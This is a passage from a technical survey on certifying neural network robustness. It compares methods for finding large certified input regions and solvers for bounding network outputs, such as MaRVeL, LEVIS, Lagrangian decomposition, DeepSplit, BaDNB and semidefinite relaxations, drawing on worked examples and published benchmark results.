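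Attacks provide some independent evidence about the ranking. When Li and colleagues restricted an attack on LeNet to the pixels with the narrowest certified intervals, it still fooled the network on every MNIST image tested, and the summed pixel change fell from 28.8 to 19.5. This suggests that these pixels are among the most vulnerable. Using the narrowest intervals from Liu and colleagues' symmetric boxes instead gave a summed change of 22.7. However, the restricted attacks changed fewer pixels by larger amounts, and the Euclidean size of the change rose from 2.22 to 3.04 with the asymmetric boxes. The ranking therefore helps find a small set of pixels that suffices for an attack, but restricting the attack to those pixels does not minimize the change by every measure.

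## Other ways to find a large certified region

The searches described so far need a differentiable bound, and such a bound is loose. An exact verifier avoids this looseness, but it works through on/off settings of the ReLUs, so it provides no formula to differentiate. Researchers have found several ways to search with an exact verifier without such a formula. Others use the threat to fix the shape of the box before certifying it.

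### Growing a box with an exact verifier

*VeNuS* (2022) uses a verifier's results to find the directions in which a non-uniform box can still grow. One version treats the verifier as a black box, and another computes a gradient inside it. On average, the sides of its boxes were 1.28 times as long as those of uniform boxes.

MaRVeL, a system by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, applies the same idea with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each of these variables records whether one ReLU is on, so the minimum is the true worst margin. The search maximises the sum of the side lengths plus a weight times the worst margin. It starts with a box containing only the data point and repeats these steps:

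1. Bound the margins with a fast linear relaxation and set aside every rival class that this already rules out.
2. Solve a MILP for each remaining rival. The solver returns the smallest margin and the inputs where it occurs, called the weakest points.
3. If the box is safe, compute the gradient of the margin at the weakest points by back-propagation. Then move the limits a small step, lengthening the sides and shifting them away from those points.
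4. If the box is unsafe, return to the last safe box and freeze the limits whose last step let in the adversarial examples.

Limits also freeze at the edge of the input range. The search ends when every limit is frozen or progress becomes too slow.

In the two-input network, the symmetric box (0.5, 0.5) has a true worst margin of 1, which occurs wherever x1 = 0.5. At one such point, (0.5, 0), the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0), so the search can initially widen x2 without reducing the worst margin. The linear bound has gradient (−2, −1), so it falls as x2 widens even though the true worst margin initially stays the same.

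Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that no side of the final box can grow if the MILPs are exact, the steps are small, and each failure freezes as few limits as possible. Their implementation freezes more limits because rules that freeze fewer led to many failed boxes in their tests. Within an hour, those rules reached at most 80 per cent of the implementation's average side length.

A box that cannot grow is not necessarily the largest. If x1 cannot go below −2, the two-input network has a safe box of area 6, with x1 from −2 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1. No side of this box can move outwards, but the box with x1 from −2 to 0 and x2 from −2 to 2 has area 8. The box of area 8 also has the larger sum of side lengths, so MaRVeL's objective favours it even though it has no room to the right. Similarly, on a trained network, MaRVeL's final box around the data point (0.075, 0.93) lets the first feature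 rise by 0.803 but fall by only 0.01. The box has little room to the left because it extends far down in the second feature, and an adversarial example lies just to the left of that lower part.

### A direct comparison

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL with both searches based on the augmented Lagrangian method, using 50 inputs per network and a limit of one hour per input. The table gives average side lengths.

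| Data and number of neurons | Uniform, linear bound | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Uniform, MILP | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| PDF malware, 200 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| MNIST, 200 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 0.024 | 0.0295 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.191 |
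| Fashion-MNIST, 500 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

The sides of MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.2 times as long as those of Liu and colleagues' boxes and 5 times as long as those of Li and colleagues'. Most of the gain comes from the verifier. On the larger MNIST network, replacing the linear bound with a MILP lengthens the sides of the uniform box from 0.020 to 0.068, and letting the side lengths differ then raises their average to 0.10. On all seven networks, the uniform MILP box has longer sides on average than the non-uniform boxes from the linear bound.

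Measuring boxes by their average side length favours MaRVeL, which maximises the sum of the side lengths, whereas the other two methods maximise their product. For example, a box with half its sides at 0.2 and the other half at zero has an average side length of 0.1 but no volume. On a small network with two inputs, however, where the boxes could also be compared with the best possible ones, MaRVeL's average side length was 93 per cent of the optimum, while the other two methods reached at most 26 per cent.

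The table also gives some evidence of how much separate left and right limits help. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built their version of Li and colleagues' method by extending Liu and colleagues' code, so both searches used the same kind of bound. In that comparison, separate limits lengthened the average side by at most 14 per cent, and on one network the average fell slightly. Li and colleagues reported a gain of a third on a Fashion-MNIST network, but they used the geometric mean, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

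The choice of method also changes the pictures made from the boxes. With the linear bound, the pixels with the widest intervals were in the background, but with MaRVeL some were part of the digit or garment. This supports the suspicion that the earlier pictures partly reflected the looseness of the bound. The difference may also arise because MaRVeL keeps pixel values within the input range, so a black background pixel's interval can extend only toward brighter values.

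MaRVeL took 34 minutes per input on average, about 20 times as long as the other methods. To limit the time, it encodes at most 200 ReLUs per layer exactly, relaxes the rest, and stops each MILP after 100 seconds. According to the paper, a solver that runs out of time returns its current best solution. That solution gives only an upper bound on the minimum margin, so a certificate must use the solver's proven lower bound instead.

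The largest network tested was a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,368 neurons. The non-uniform box certified for it had an average side length of 0.005, compared with 0.003 for the uniform box. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.005 is only slightly more than the gap between two adjacent brightness levels.

### Widening one limit at a time

A simpler search widens one limit of the box by a fixed amount, runs the verifier to check whether the box is still safe, and repeats until it is not. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* proposed this method for explaining predictions. The search works with any verifier, but small increments require many verifier calls, and with large increments the search can stop well short of the boundary.

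Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the increments with one optimisation per limit. Their Onestep method finds the nearest value of a feature at which the prediction can change while the other features vary within their current ranges, and sets the limit just short of that value. An MNIST image could require 1,568 exact optimisations, two for each pixel.

Twostep keeps only a fraction of each range on a first pass and widens the ranges on a second, so that the result depends less on the order of the features. Suppose the fraction is one half and x2 comes first in the two-input network, with x1 again at least −2. On the first pass, x2 can move by 2 in each direction, and Twostep keeps 1. Then x1 can rise by 1, and Twostep keeps 0.5. On the second pass, x2 grows to 1.5 in each direction and x1 cannot rise further, which gives a box with an area of 7.5. With the same order, Onestep reaches an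 area of 8 but leaves x1 no room to rise.

Sampling can suggest a candidate region before any call to the verifier. In *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande et al. (2026) look for starting states from which a neural controller is sure to reach a target. They simulate many sample points, fit a candidate box to those that succeed, and check the whole box with a sound over-approximation. If the check fails, they sample again inside the box.

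This kind of search also works on much larger networks when only a few quantities can vary. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) varies a small set of image features instead of individual pixels. It verifies the region piece by piece, choosing the size of each piece based on how quickly previous steps ran and which ones failed. On models including ImageNet classifiers, it verified at least 96 per cent of the largest certifiable diameter.

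A box cannot follow a slanted boundary, however well one chooses its limits. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) instead derives logical formulas for regions of other shapes. It reports that interval-based regions were sometimes only lines or single points, because boundaries in other dimensions blocked their expansion. The interval-based formulas were simpler, though, which makes them easier for a person to read.

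### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimises the distance from a centre point to an input whose margin is zero or less, rather than minimising the margin in a given region. If the solver finds the true minimum, every closer input is safe, so one exact solve replaces a bisection. When distance means the largest change in any feature, the safe "ball" around the centre is a box with the same width in every feature.

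On networks with 894 neurons, the MILP version took 10.48 seconds per solve for MNIST and 17.47 for CIFAR-10, while a faster version took 1.34 and 5.96 seconds. The faster version writes each ReLU's input as p − q and its output as p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero. A local solver can handle these continuous variables quickly but may stop too early, so a second stage fixes the ReLUs that are clearly on or off and solves a small MILP over those with p = q = 0.

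With straight-line distance in the two-input network, the local solver may stop at (1, 1), which is the nearest tie if the second ReLU stays off, at a distance of √2. That ReLU's argument, x1 − x2, is zero there, so the second stage tries the ReLU both on and off and finds the true nearest tie at (1, 0), at a distance of 1.

The second stage does not correct every mistake. For example, a network with one input could have the margin 1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 2). From x = 0, the nearest tie is at −1, but a local solver could stop at the tie at 3. Neither ReLU's argument is zero there, so the second stage would keep both settings and report a radius of 3. Such errors make the region too large, unlike errors in a relaxation, which make it too small. Chehade and colleagues state that their solution is globally optimal only if the on/off settings from the first stage are correct. They measured small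 gaps from the optimum, at most 0.004, but a radius from the fast solver still needs an exact check before it counts as a certificate.

LEVIS also moves the centre. Its LEVIS-α algorithm finds boundary points in several directions, moves the centre to their average, and repeats until the ball touches the boundary on nearly opposite sides. On a power-grid task with three inputs, this gave radii 3 to 9 times as large as those from two methods with a fixed centre. In the two-input network with x1 ≥ −2, moving the centre to (−2/3, 0) allows a safe square of half-width 4/3 instead of 1. This square still contains the original data point, but the algorithm doesn't require that, so it is better suited to finding a safe operating range for a controller than to certifying a particular image.

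The other algorithm, LEVIS-β, collects many balls to cover more of the safe region. On MNIST, most of these balls had radii below 0.07. Adding balls is an inefficient way to gain volume with 784 features, since widening a single cube by 1 per cent gives it as much volume as about 2,400 separate cubes of the original size.

### Fixing the shape in advance

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses the threat to determine where the region is wide, rather than the network as in the methods above. Each feature j can move by up to ε/ωj, where ωj is its weight, so only the scale ε remains to be certified. A full matrix of weights can also describe correlated changes, an extension that Liu and colleagues had left to future work. The certificate comes from the dual of a linear program, with only one term modified to account for how far the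 weighted input can move. The largest certifiable ε can be found by bisection, without derivatives.

In malware detection, some features, such as the permissions that a malicious Android app needs, cannot change without breaking the program, so their half-widths should be zero. Among the other features, Erdemir and colleagues suggest wider intervals for those that matter more to the output, because an attacker would concentrate on them. Maximising the volume tends to do the opposite and widen the intervals of features that have little effect on the output.

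Suppose an attacker of the two-input network can change x1 twice as much as x2. Under the linear bound, the largest certifiable box of that shape is (0.8, 0.4). The box with the largest volume, (0.5, 1), covers this attacker only up to (0.5, 0.25). A preset shape is therefore better when one knows which inputs can vary and by how much.

Control systems often meet this condition. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, 2025) point out that sensor readings such as speed, distance and angle have physical meanings and natural limits. They also note that a small uniform region around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence, so certifying it may have little relevance to real text.

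The evidence that preset shapes are easier to certify is mixed. On a spam detector at ε = 0.3, Erdemir and colleagues certified 34.7 per cent of samples with a uniform region and 76.8 per cent with one based on each feature's correlation with the label. But their formula scales the weights so that none exceeds 1, so at the same ε the second region would contain the first and should be harder to certify. The experiment probably scaled the regions differently, in which case the percentages don't compare equal threats. In a randomised smoothing test at an average perturbation size of 2.8, a suitable shape raised the certified share from 61.8 to 90.1 per cent for the network trained on non-uniform perturbations.

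### Cost and tightness

| Method | Needed from the verifier | Tightness | Largest test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Derivatives for every limit | Loose | 3 × 1,024 neurons | 0.1 to 4 minutes per input in Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tests |
| Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen | Worst margin and weakest points | Exact, or partly relaxed on wide layers | 4,368 neurons | 21 to 52 minutes per input |
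| Chehade and colleagues | Nearest adversarial example | Exact with the full MILP | 894 neurons | 1 to 17 seconds per ball |
| Erdemir and colleagues | Yes or no at each scale | Loose | Malware detector with 2,381 inputs (trained), spam detector with 31 (certified) | One bound per scale |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful. Still, the table suggests a combination that needs little computation. One could use the augmented Lagrangian method to choose the proportions of the box and then enlarge the whole box by bisection with an exact verifier. In the two-input network, this would stretch the linear box from (0.5, 1) to (0.67, 1.33), raising its area from 50 to 89 per cent of that of the largest safe symmetric box. The bisection would need about ten yes-or-no answers from the verifier, whereas MaRVeL needed 90 steps in its own two-input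 example, with at least one MILP in each. The combination would not correct any error in the proportions, but it would remove much of the loss from certifying the final box with a loose bound.

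## Bounding the output over a fixed region by splitting the network

Often a researcher knows the box from the start, for example because an attacker can change each pixel by at most 2/255. The task is then to find the best lower bound v for that one box. A slower but tighter bound than Algorithm 1's is practical here, because there is no need to differentiate it with respect to the half-widths or recompute it for hundreds of candidate boxes.

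The triangle relaxation is a natural choice. It is a linear program, so general-purpose solvers can find its exact minimum, but Salman and colleagues' experiments showed that they are slow on networks. These solvers treat the network as a list of equations and inequalities and do not use its division into layers. Two groups have used the augmented Lagrangian method to solve the same program layer by layer on graphics processors.

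### Two copies of every hidden value

The numbers that pass from one layer to the next tie the layers together. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut these ties by giving each hidden layer's values z(k), the arguments of its ReLUs, two copies. Copy A, zA(k), is the output of the part of the network before the cut, and copy B, zB(k), is the input to the part after it. The linear program then consists of separate parts and one condition that joins them:

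- The first part contains the input x, which must lie in the box, and zA(1) = W(1)x + b(1).
- Part k contains zB(k), the ReLU outputs h(k), which must lie in the triangles above zB(k), and zA(k+1) = W(k+1)h(k) + b(k+1).
- The copies must agree, so zA(k) = zB(k) for every hidden layer.

Drawing the triangles first requires bounds on every hidden neuron. For each layer, Bunel and colleagues use the tighter of the bounds given by interval propagation and a parallel-line method.

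The ordinary Lagrangian drops the agreement condition and puts a price on disagreement instead. The dual bound q(λ) is the minimum, over all the parts, of

margin + the sum over hidden layers of λ(k)·(zB(k) − zA(k)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. When the copies agree, the price terms vanish and only the margin is left. The minimum over all values, agreeing or not, can't be higher than the minimum over agreeing ones, so q(λ) is a valid lower bound for any multipliers.

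The bound is also quick to compute, because each variable now belongs to only one part. In the first part, the minimum is found by setting each input feature to one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the other parts, each unstable ReLU has a linear objective over a triangle, so its minimum can be found by checking the three corners. The matrix multiplications are the same as those in a forward and backward pass through the network, so they run efficiently on GPUs.

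### The dual bound on the two-input network

In the two-input network with ε = (0.5, 1), the values z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both range from −1.5 to 1.5, so each ReLU's triangle has corners at (−1.5, 0), (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). If both neurons have the same multiplier λ, each ReLU contributes the smallest value of λz − h at the three corners, which is the smallest of −1.5λ, 0 and 1.5λ − 1.5. The first part contributes the minimum of −λ(x1 + x2) − λ(x1 − x2) = −2λ·x1. This minimum is −λ when λ is positive.

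| λ for both neurons | 2 plus the two ReLUs | Input part | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |

With λ = 0, disagreement is not penalized, and the result is the interval bound, 2 − 2ε1 − 2ε2 = −1. With λ = 1/2, the result is the linear bound, 2 − 2ε1 − ε2 = 0, because 1/2 is also the slope of the parallel lines. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) proves that for ReLU networks every propagation bound, including CROWN's, equals q at some set of multipliers, which one backward pass through the network can compute. A solver can therefore start from such a bound and improve it.

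Here the dual bound is already at its best value, 0, which is the optimum of the triangle relaxation. The convex relaxation barrier keeps it below the true worst margin of 0.5. Leaving the ReLUs exact wouldn't raise the bound, because all three corners of each triangle lie on the ReLU's graph.

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues published a dual method that has the same optimum but uses two sets of multipliers, one for the linear equations and one for the ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues prove that using the first set from any solution of that method in q gives a bound at least as good. In the two-input network, with the first set at 1/2 and the second at 0, the earlier method gives a bound of only −3, while q gives 0. Raising the second set to 1 brings the earlier method's bound to 0 as well, but splitting the network removes the need to search for the second set.

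### From the dual bound to the proximal solver

The obvious way to improve the multipliers is to follow the slope of q, which equals the remaining disagreement, zB − zA. But q is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and its maximum usually lies at a kink. In the example, the disagreement is 1 when λ is between 0 and 1/2, and −2 just above 1/2 (taking x2 = 0, since x2 makes no difference when the two multipliers are equal). With a fixed step size of 0.2, the multipliers go from 0.25 to 0.45, then to 0.65, then back to 0.25, and the bound never rises above −0.1. This kind of ascent, called a supergradient method, has to shrink its steps as it goes. Bunel and colleagues reduced their step size from 0.01 to 0.0001.

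Their second solver, which they call proximal, is the augmented Lagrangian method applied to the split network. It adds (ρ/2)·‖zB(k) − zA(k)‖² to the Lagrangian for each hidden layer, minimises over all the copies, and then updates the multipliers as before:

λ(k) ← λ(k) + ρ·(zB(k) − zA(k)).

(In their paper, ρ is the multiplier and 1/η is the penalty coefficient.) If the minimisation is exact, the new multipliers are those that maximise

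q(λ′) − ‖λ′ − λ‖²/(2ρ),

the dual bound minus a charge for moving away from the old multipliers. A kink does no harm here, since this maximum can sit right on it. In the example, starting from λ = 0 with ρ = 1, the inner minimum has zA = 0.5 and zB = 1 for both neurons. The disagreement is 0.5, so a single update takes λ to 1/2, the best value.

The difficulty lies in the inner problem. Expanding the square produces products of zA and zB, which belong to different parts, so one can no longer minimise each part separately, and there is no formula for the joint minimum. Bunel and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which goes through the parts in turn:

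1. Replace the objective with its linear approximation at the current values.
2. Minimise this approximation over the part. This is the same corner-picking calculation as for q, with λ + ρ·(zB − zA) in place of λ.
3. Move from the current values towards that minimum by the best fraction between 0 and 1. Along the line between them the objective is a parabola, so the fraction has a formula.

The new values are a weighted average of two points in the box or the triangle, so they stay inside it.

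In the example, suppose the algorithm starts with x = (0, 0), both copies B at 1.5, λ = 0 and ρ = 1. The multiplier for the first part is 1.5, and the update moves x1 all the way to 0.5. The multiplier for each ReLU is then 1, which gives the corner (−1.5, 0), but the best step goes only 1/6 of the way there. This gives zB = 1 and h = 1.25, which is already the inner minimum.

Larger networks need many passes, but Bunel and colleagues stop after two for each update of the multipliers, so the updates only approximate those of the augmented Lagrangian method. The final answer is still valid because the algorithm ends by computing q at the last multipliers.

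Bunel and colleagues make the unusual choice of lowering ρ, from 0.1 to 0.002 in their main test of bounds, whereas Liu and colleagues never let it fall from one round to the next. In the search for a large box, the final ρ has to be high enough to bring the box close to satisfying v ≥ 0. Here the copies don't have to agree at the end, and ρ serves mainly as a step size for the multipliers. Smaller steps help near the maximum.

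Bunel and colleagues first measured how close each solver came to the exact optimum of the linear program. They used a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave the solvers equal average time. On average, the proximal solver came closest, followed by supergradient ascent on q and then the method of Dvijotham and colleagues. A commercial solver, Gurobi, found the exact optimum but was far slower. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved little time, because each of its steps is slow. The test computed upper bounds on the margins, so it shows how tight the solvers' bounds are and how fast they run but doesn't certify any images.

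### Inside branch and bound

A bound no tighter than the triangle relaxation's is most useful as part of an exact verifier. Branch and bound splits unstable ReLUs into on and off cases, discards each case whose lower bound is positive, and splits the rest again.

In the two-input network with ε = (0.5, 1), the bound before any splitting is 0. To find the exact worst margin, we start by splitting the first ReLU. The bound rises to 0.5 when that ReLU is off, but stays at 0 when it is on because the second ReLU's triangle is as large as before. Splitting the second ReLU when the first is on gives bounds of 1 if the second is on and 0.5 if it is off. The lowest of the three final bounds, 0.5, is the true worst margin.

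Verifying an image classifier can require thousands of such cases, so the time needed to compute each bound matters as much as how tight the bound is. Bunel and colleagues replaced the linear-program solver in an existing branch-and-bound verifier and left the rest nearly unchanged. They tested it on 1,666 CIFAR-10 properties for a base network, 300 for a wide one and 250 for a deep one, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

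| Bounding method | Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Deep, 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| Dvijotham and colleagues' dual | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Split network, supergradient | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| Split network, proximal | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

Gurobi was much slower than the other methods, and much of the gap comes from hardware. Gurobi ran on one processor core and solved the cases one by one, while the other methods bounded 200 or 300 cases at once on a graphics processor. Splitting the network cut the time by 12 to 23 per cent compared with the earlier dual. The quadratic penalty, which is what makes the solver an augmented Lagrangian method, saved only another 1 to 3 per cent.

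De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 properties per network, this time letting Gurobi use six cores. The proximal solver was about 10 per cent faster than supergradient ascent on the wide and deep networks and 4 per cent slower on the base network. They also tried the fast propagation bounds alone, without improving the multipliers. These take about a thousandth of the time per bound, but they were so loose that verification timed out on 53 to 84 per cent of the properties, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for the proximal solver. Another advantage of an iterative solver is that it can start each new case from the multipliers of the case it was split from.

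De Palma and colleagues then rebuilt the rest of the verifier around this solver and called the result BaDNB. It differs from the earlier verifier in three ways.

The first is how it chooses the ReLU to split. One backward pass gives every unstable ReLU a rough score, and the top one or two in each layer become candidates. For each candidate, BaDNB computes fast bounds for both the on and off cases, and it splits the ReLU whose worse case has the highest bound. This favours splits that improve the bound in both cases.

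The second change is to compute the limits on the hidden neurons only once, before any splitting, which leaves the triangles larger than necessary. On the base network, this raised the average number of cases from about 57,000 to 97,000, but each case took so much less time that the total time fell from 385 to 329 seconds.

Third, BaDNB sets the number of iterations for each bound as it runs. Splits deeper in the tree bring smaller gains, and at some depth tightening the bounds helps more than splitting again.

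On the deep network, replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver reduced the average time from 783 to 207 seconds, and changes to the rest of the verifier reduced it further to 10.5 seconds. On the base network, the same two steps reduced it from 1,352 to 809 seconds and then to 309. The changes to the rest of the verifier brought a larger speed-up than the solver did on both networks, although they rely on fast bounds.

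De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, that other researchers had trained for certifiability. BaDNB ran out of time on 4.9 per cent of the properties for the smaller network and 14.3 per cent for the larger, compared with 25.6 and 35.7 per cent for the old verifier with Gurobi.

### DeepSplit: more copies and no inner loop

*DeepSplit* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2021) criticises the proximal solver for solving its inner problem iteratively, which takes time, and because the errors from stopping early accumulate from one multiplier update to the next. The DeepSplit method avoids the inner loop by adding more copies and giving up the joint minimisation.

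DeepSplit treats each linear step and each set of ReLUs as a layer of its own. The values between two layers now exist in three versions: a central one, a copy for the layer that produces them, and a copy for the layer that uses them. Both copies must agree with the central version, and each has its own multipliers. One round of the method has three steps:

1. Hold the copies fixed and update the central values. The input moves to the nearest point in the box. The values between two layers become the average of their two copies, after a correction for the multipliers. The output also has a formula.
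2. Hold the central values fixed and update the copies. For each layer, find the nearest pair of input and output copies that satisfies the layer's equation or lies in its triangles.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to the disagreement that remains.

This is the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. Before each multiplier update, it minimises the augmented Lagrangian once over each of two groups of variables, rather than over all the variables together.

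With the other group fixed, the problem splits into small problems, most of which can be solved with a formula. For a ReLU, one finds the nearest point on each of the triangle's three sides and keeps the closest. For a linear layer with weights W, one multiplies by the inverse of I + WᵀW, where I is the identity matrix and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The inverse doesn't change, so one computes it only once, at the start. In the two-input network, multiplying by the inverse is the same as dividing by 3. For a convolutional layer, the matrix would be enormous, but a Fourier transform splits it into many small ones.

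Each round takes little computation, but the method needs many rounds. For the two-input network with ε = (0.5, 1), starting at the data point with ρ = 1, the margin at the output is −1.2 after two rounds, −0.40 after seven and 0.05 after twelve, and it is still oscillating around the optimum of 0. These intermediate values need not be lower bounds, as Chen and colleagues note, so anyone who stops the method early has to do more work to obtain a certificate.

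Because the relaxation is convex, the method converges to the relaxation's optimum. Chen and colleagues cite a guarantee that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N after N rounds, compared with 1/√N for supergradient ascent. Reducing the error tenfold would take about 10 times as many rounds under the first guarantee and 100 times as many under the second. Both guarantees are worst-case, and actual speed depends heavily on ρ. A large ρ makes the copies agree quickly, but the values then settle slowly. DeepSplit therefore adjusts ρ as it runs, doubling it when the disagreement is more than ten times a measure of how much the copies are still moving, and halving it in the opposite case.

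### What the exact relaxation adds

Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison on a CIFAR-10 network with about 60,000 hidden units, too many for Gurobi. They had trained the network to resist attacks but not to be easy to certify. Each iterative method had an average of 9 seconds per image. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test images that each method certified.

| Method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 1.5/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 2.5/255 |
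|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 42.8 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Fast linear bounds | 59.8 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Split network, supergradient | 60.5 | 41.2 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Split network, proximal | 62.4 | 43.5 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| DeepSplit | 64.0 | 45.7 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| α,β-CROWN | 65.4 | 56.0 | 37.9 | 19.9 |

Both methods with a quadratic penalty beat supergradient ascent at every radius. This is better evidence for the penalty than the small differences in the branch-and-bound tests, perhaps because the methods start each image here without multipliers from an earlier case.

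Even so, the relaxation limits the results more than the solver does. At 2/255, DeepSplit certifies 6.3 percentage points more images than the fast linear bounds, and α,β-CROWN, which also splits ReLUs, certifies a further 18.4. Chen and colleagues report that this architecture can keep 43 per cent accuracy under an attack four times as large, so many of the images that DeepSplit left uncertified were probably robust.

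They also tested networks that choose moves in Atari games, checking whether a small change to the screen could alter the move. The gains over fast linear bounds varied widely. In Bank Heist, at a radius of 0.0024, the share of frames certified rose from 12.7 to 25.9 per cent. In Pong, at a radius of 0.0004, it rose only from 96.1 to 97.4 per cent, because the linear bounds already certified nearly all frames.

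To measure speed, they used a fully connected MNIST network with four hidden layers that Gurobi could still handle. Finding the tightest limits on every hidden neuron requires solving 2,600 linear programs per image, which took Gurobi 276 seconds and DeepSplit 38 seconds. As in Bunel and colleagues' tests, Gurobi solved the programs one after another on an ordinary processor, while DeepSplit solved them in batches on a graphics processor, so the sevenfold speed-up is partly due to the hardware.

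DeepSplit was also the first method to apply the exact relaxation to ResNet18, a standard image classifier with shortcut connections. With a radius of 1/255, its lower bounds on the ten logits improved on fast linear bounds by 32 per cent on average, and its upper bounds by 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues bounded each logit separately and did not report how many more images the tighter bounds would certify.

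### Layer splitting and today's verifiers

Bound propagation combined with branch and bound has since become the leading approach. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, describe the tool in Ladner and colleagues' report on the event. It starts with CROWN's linear bounds and improves their slopes by gradient ascent. When it splits a ReLU, it adds the new on or off condition to the propagation itself. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible states from the relaxation.

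Tuning the slopes is also a way of searching over multipliers, as the dual methods do, because each propagation bound equals q at some multipliers. It needs no copies and no inner problem, and every setting it tries gives a valid bound. α,β-CROWN can also tune the limits on the hidden neurons together with the final bound, which shrinks the triangles that Bunel and colleagues and BaDNB keep fixed during their optimisation.

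The descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition don't mention layer splitting, the proximal solver or ADMM. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT, in third place, propagates zonotopes, which are regions with tilted sides, and also uses branch and bound. NeuralSAT, in fourth, combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers.

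The competition's organisers ran all tools on equal-cost hardware, as in the previous year's contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The scoring rules favour complete verifiers. A tool earns 10 points for each property that it correctly proves or refutes, nothing for an "unknown", and no bonus for speed, so a solver for the relaxation alone would score only on the easier properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then CROWN with tuned slopes but never splits, came ninth. The results therefore don't show how DeepSplit or the proximal solver would do as the bounding step of a modern verifier. Chen and colleagues left that combination to future work.

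In one test by Chen and colleagues, solving the relaxation accurately with DeepSplit gave tighter bounds than α,β-CROWN. A small network predicted how a cart with a pole balanced on it would move in 0.05 seconds, and they chained 20 copies to predict a full second. Starting from a small box of positions and speeds, 1,000 simulated carts ended up between −1.74 and −0.91 metres. With 1,470 seconds per bound, DeepSplit computed bounds of −4.19 and 3.00 metres on the cart's final position, while α,β-CROWN computed bounds of −38.38 and 37.08 metres.

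The chained network has 40 ReLU layers, and loose bounds in one layer widen the triangle relaxations in all later layers. DeepSplit solved the relaxation for each hidden neuron as well as for the output, which probably explains most of its advantage. α,β-CROWN ran with its default settings, in a version from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison may differ today.

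## Semidefinite relaxations and low-rank solvers

The layer-splitting solvers quickly reach the optimum of the triangle relaxation but can't improve on that bound. Semidefinite relaxations can give a better bound because they keep track of the products of neurons' values as well as the values themselves, but they are much harder to solve. One way to shrink them is the Burer–Monteiro factorisation. Burer and Monteiro solved the smaller problem with the augmented Lagrangian method.

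### ReLU as quadratic constraints

A number h equals ReLU(z) exactly when

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h·(h − z) = 0.

The two inequalities make h at least as large as both 0 and z, and the equation makes h equal to one of them. Box constraints can also be written as quadratic constraints, since |x1| ≤ ε1 is equivalent to x1² ≤ ε1².

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) describe the next step in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*. For the two-input network, the products of every pair of the values 1, x1, x2, h1 and h2 form a 5 by 5 matrix P, and every constraint is linear in the entries of P. A matrix of actual products is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank 1 (all its rows are multiples of a single row). The relaxation requires P to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank condition, so it is exact only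 if it has an optimal solution of rank 1. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) give conditions for this in a related relaxation of single-layer networks, in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*. For boxes, their result covers only diagonal weight matrices, where each neuron depends on one input.

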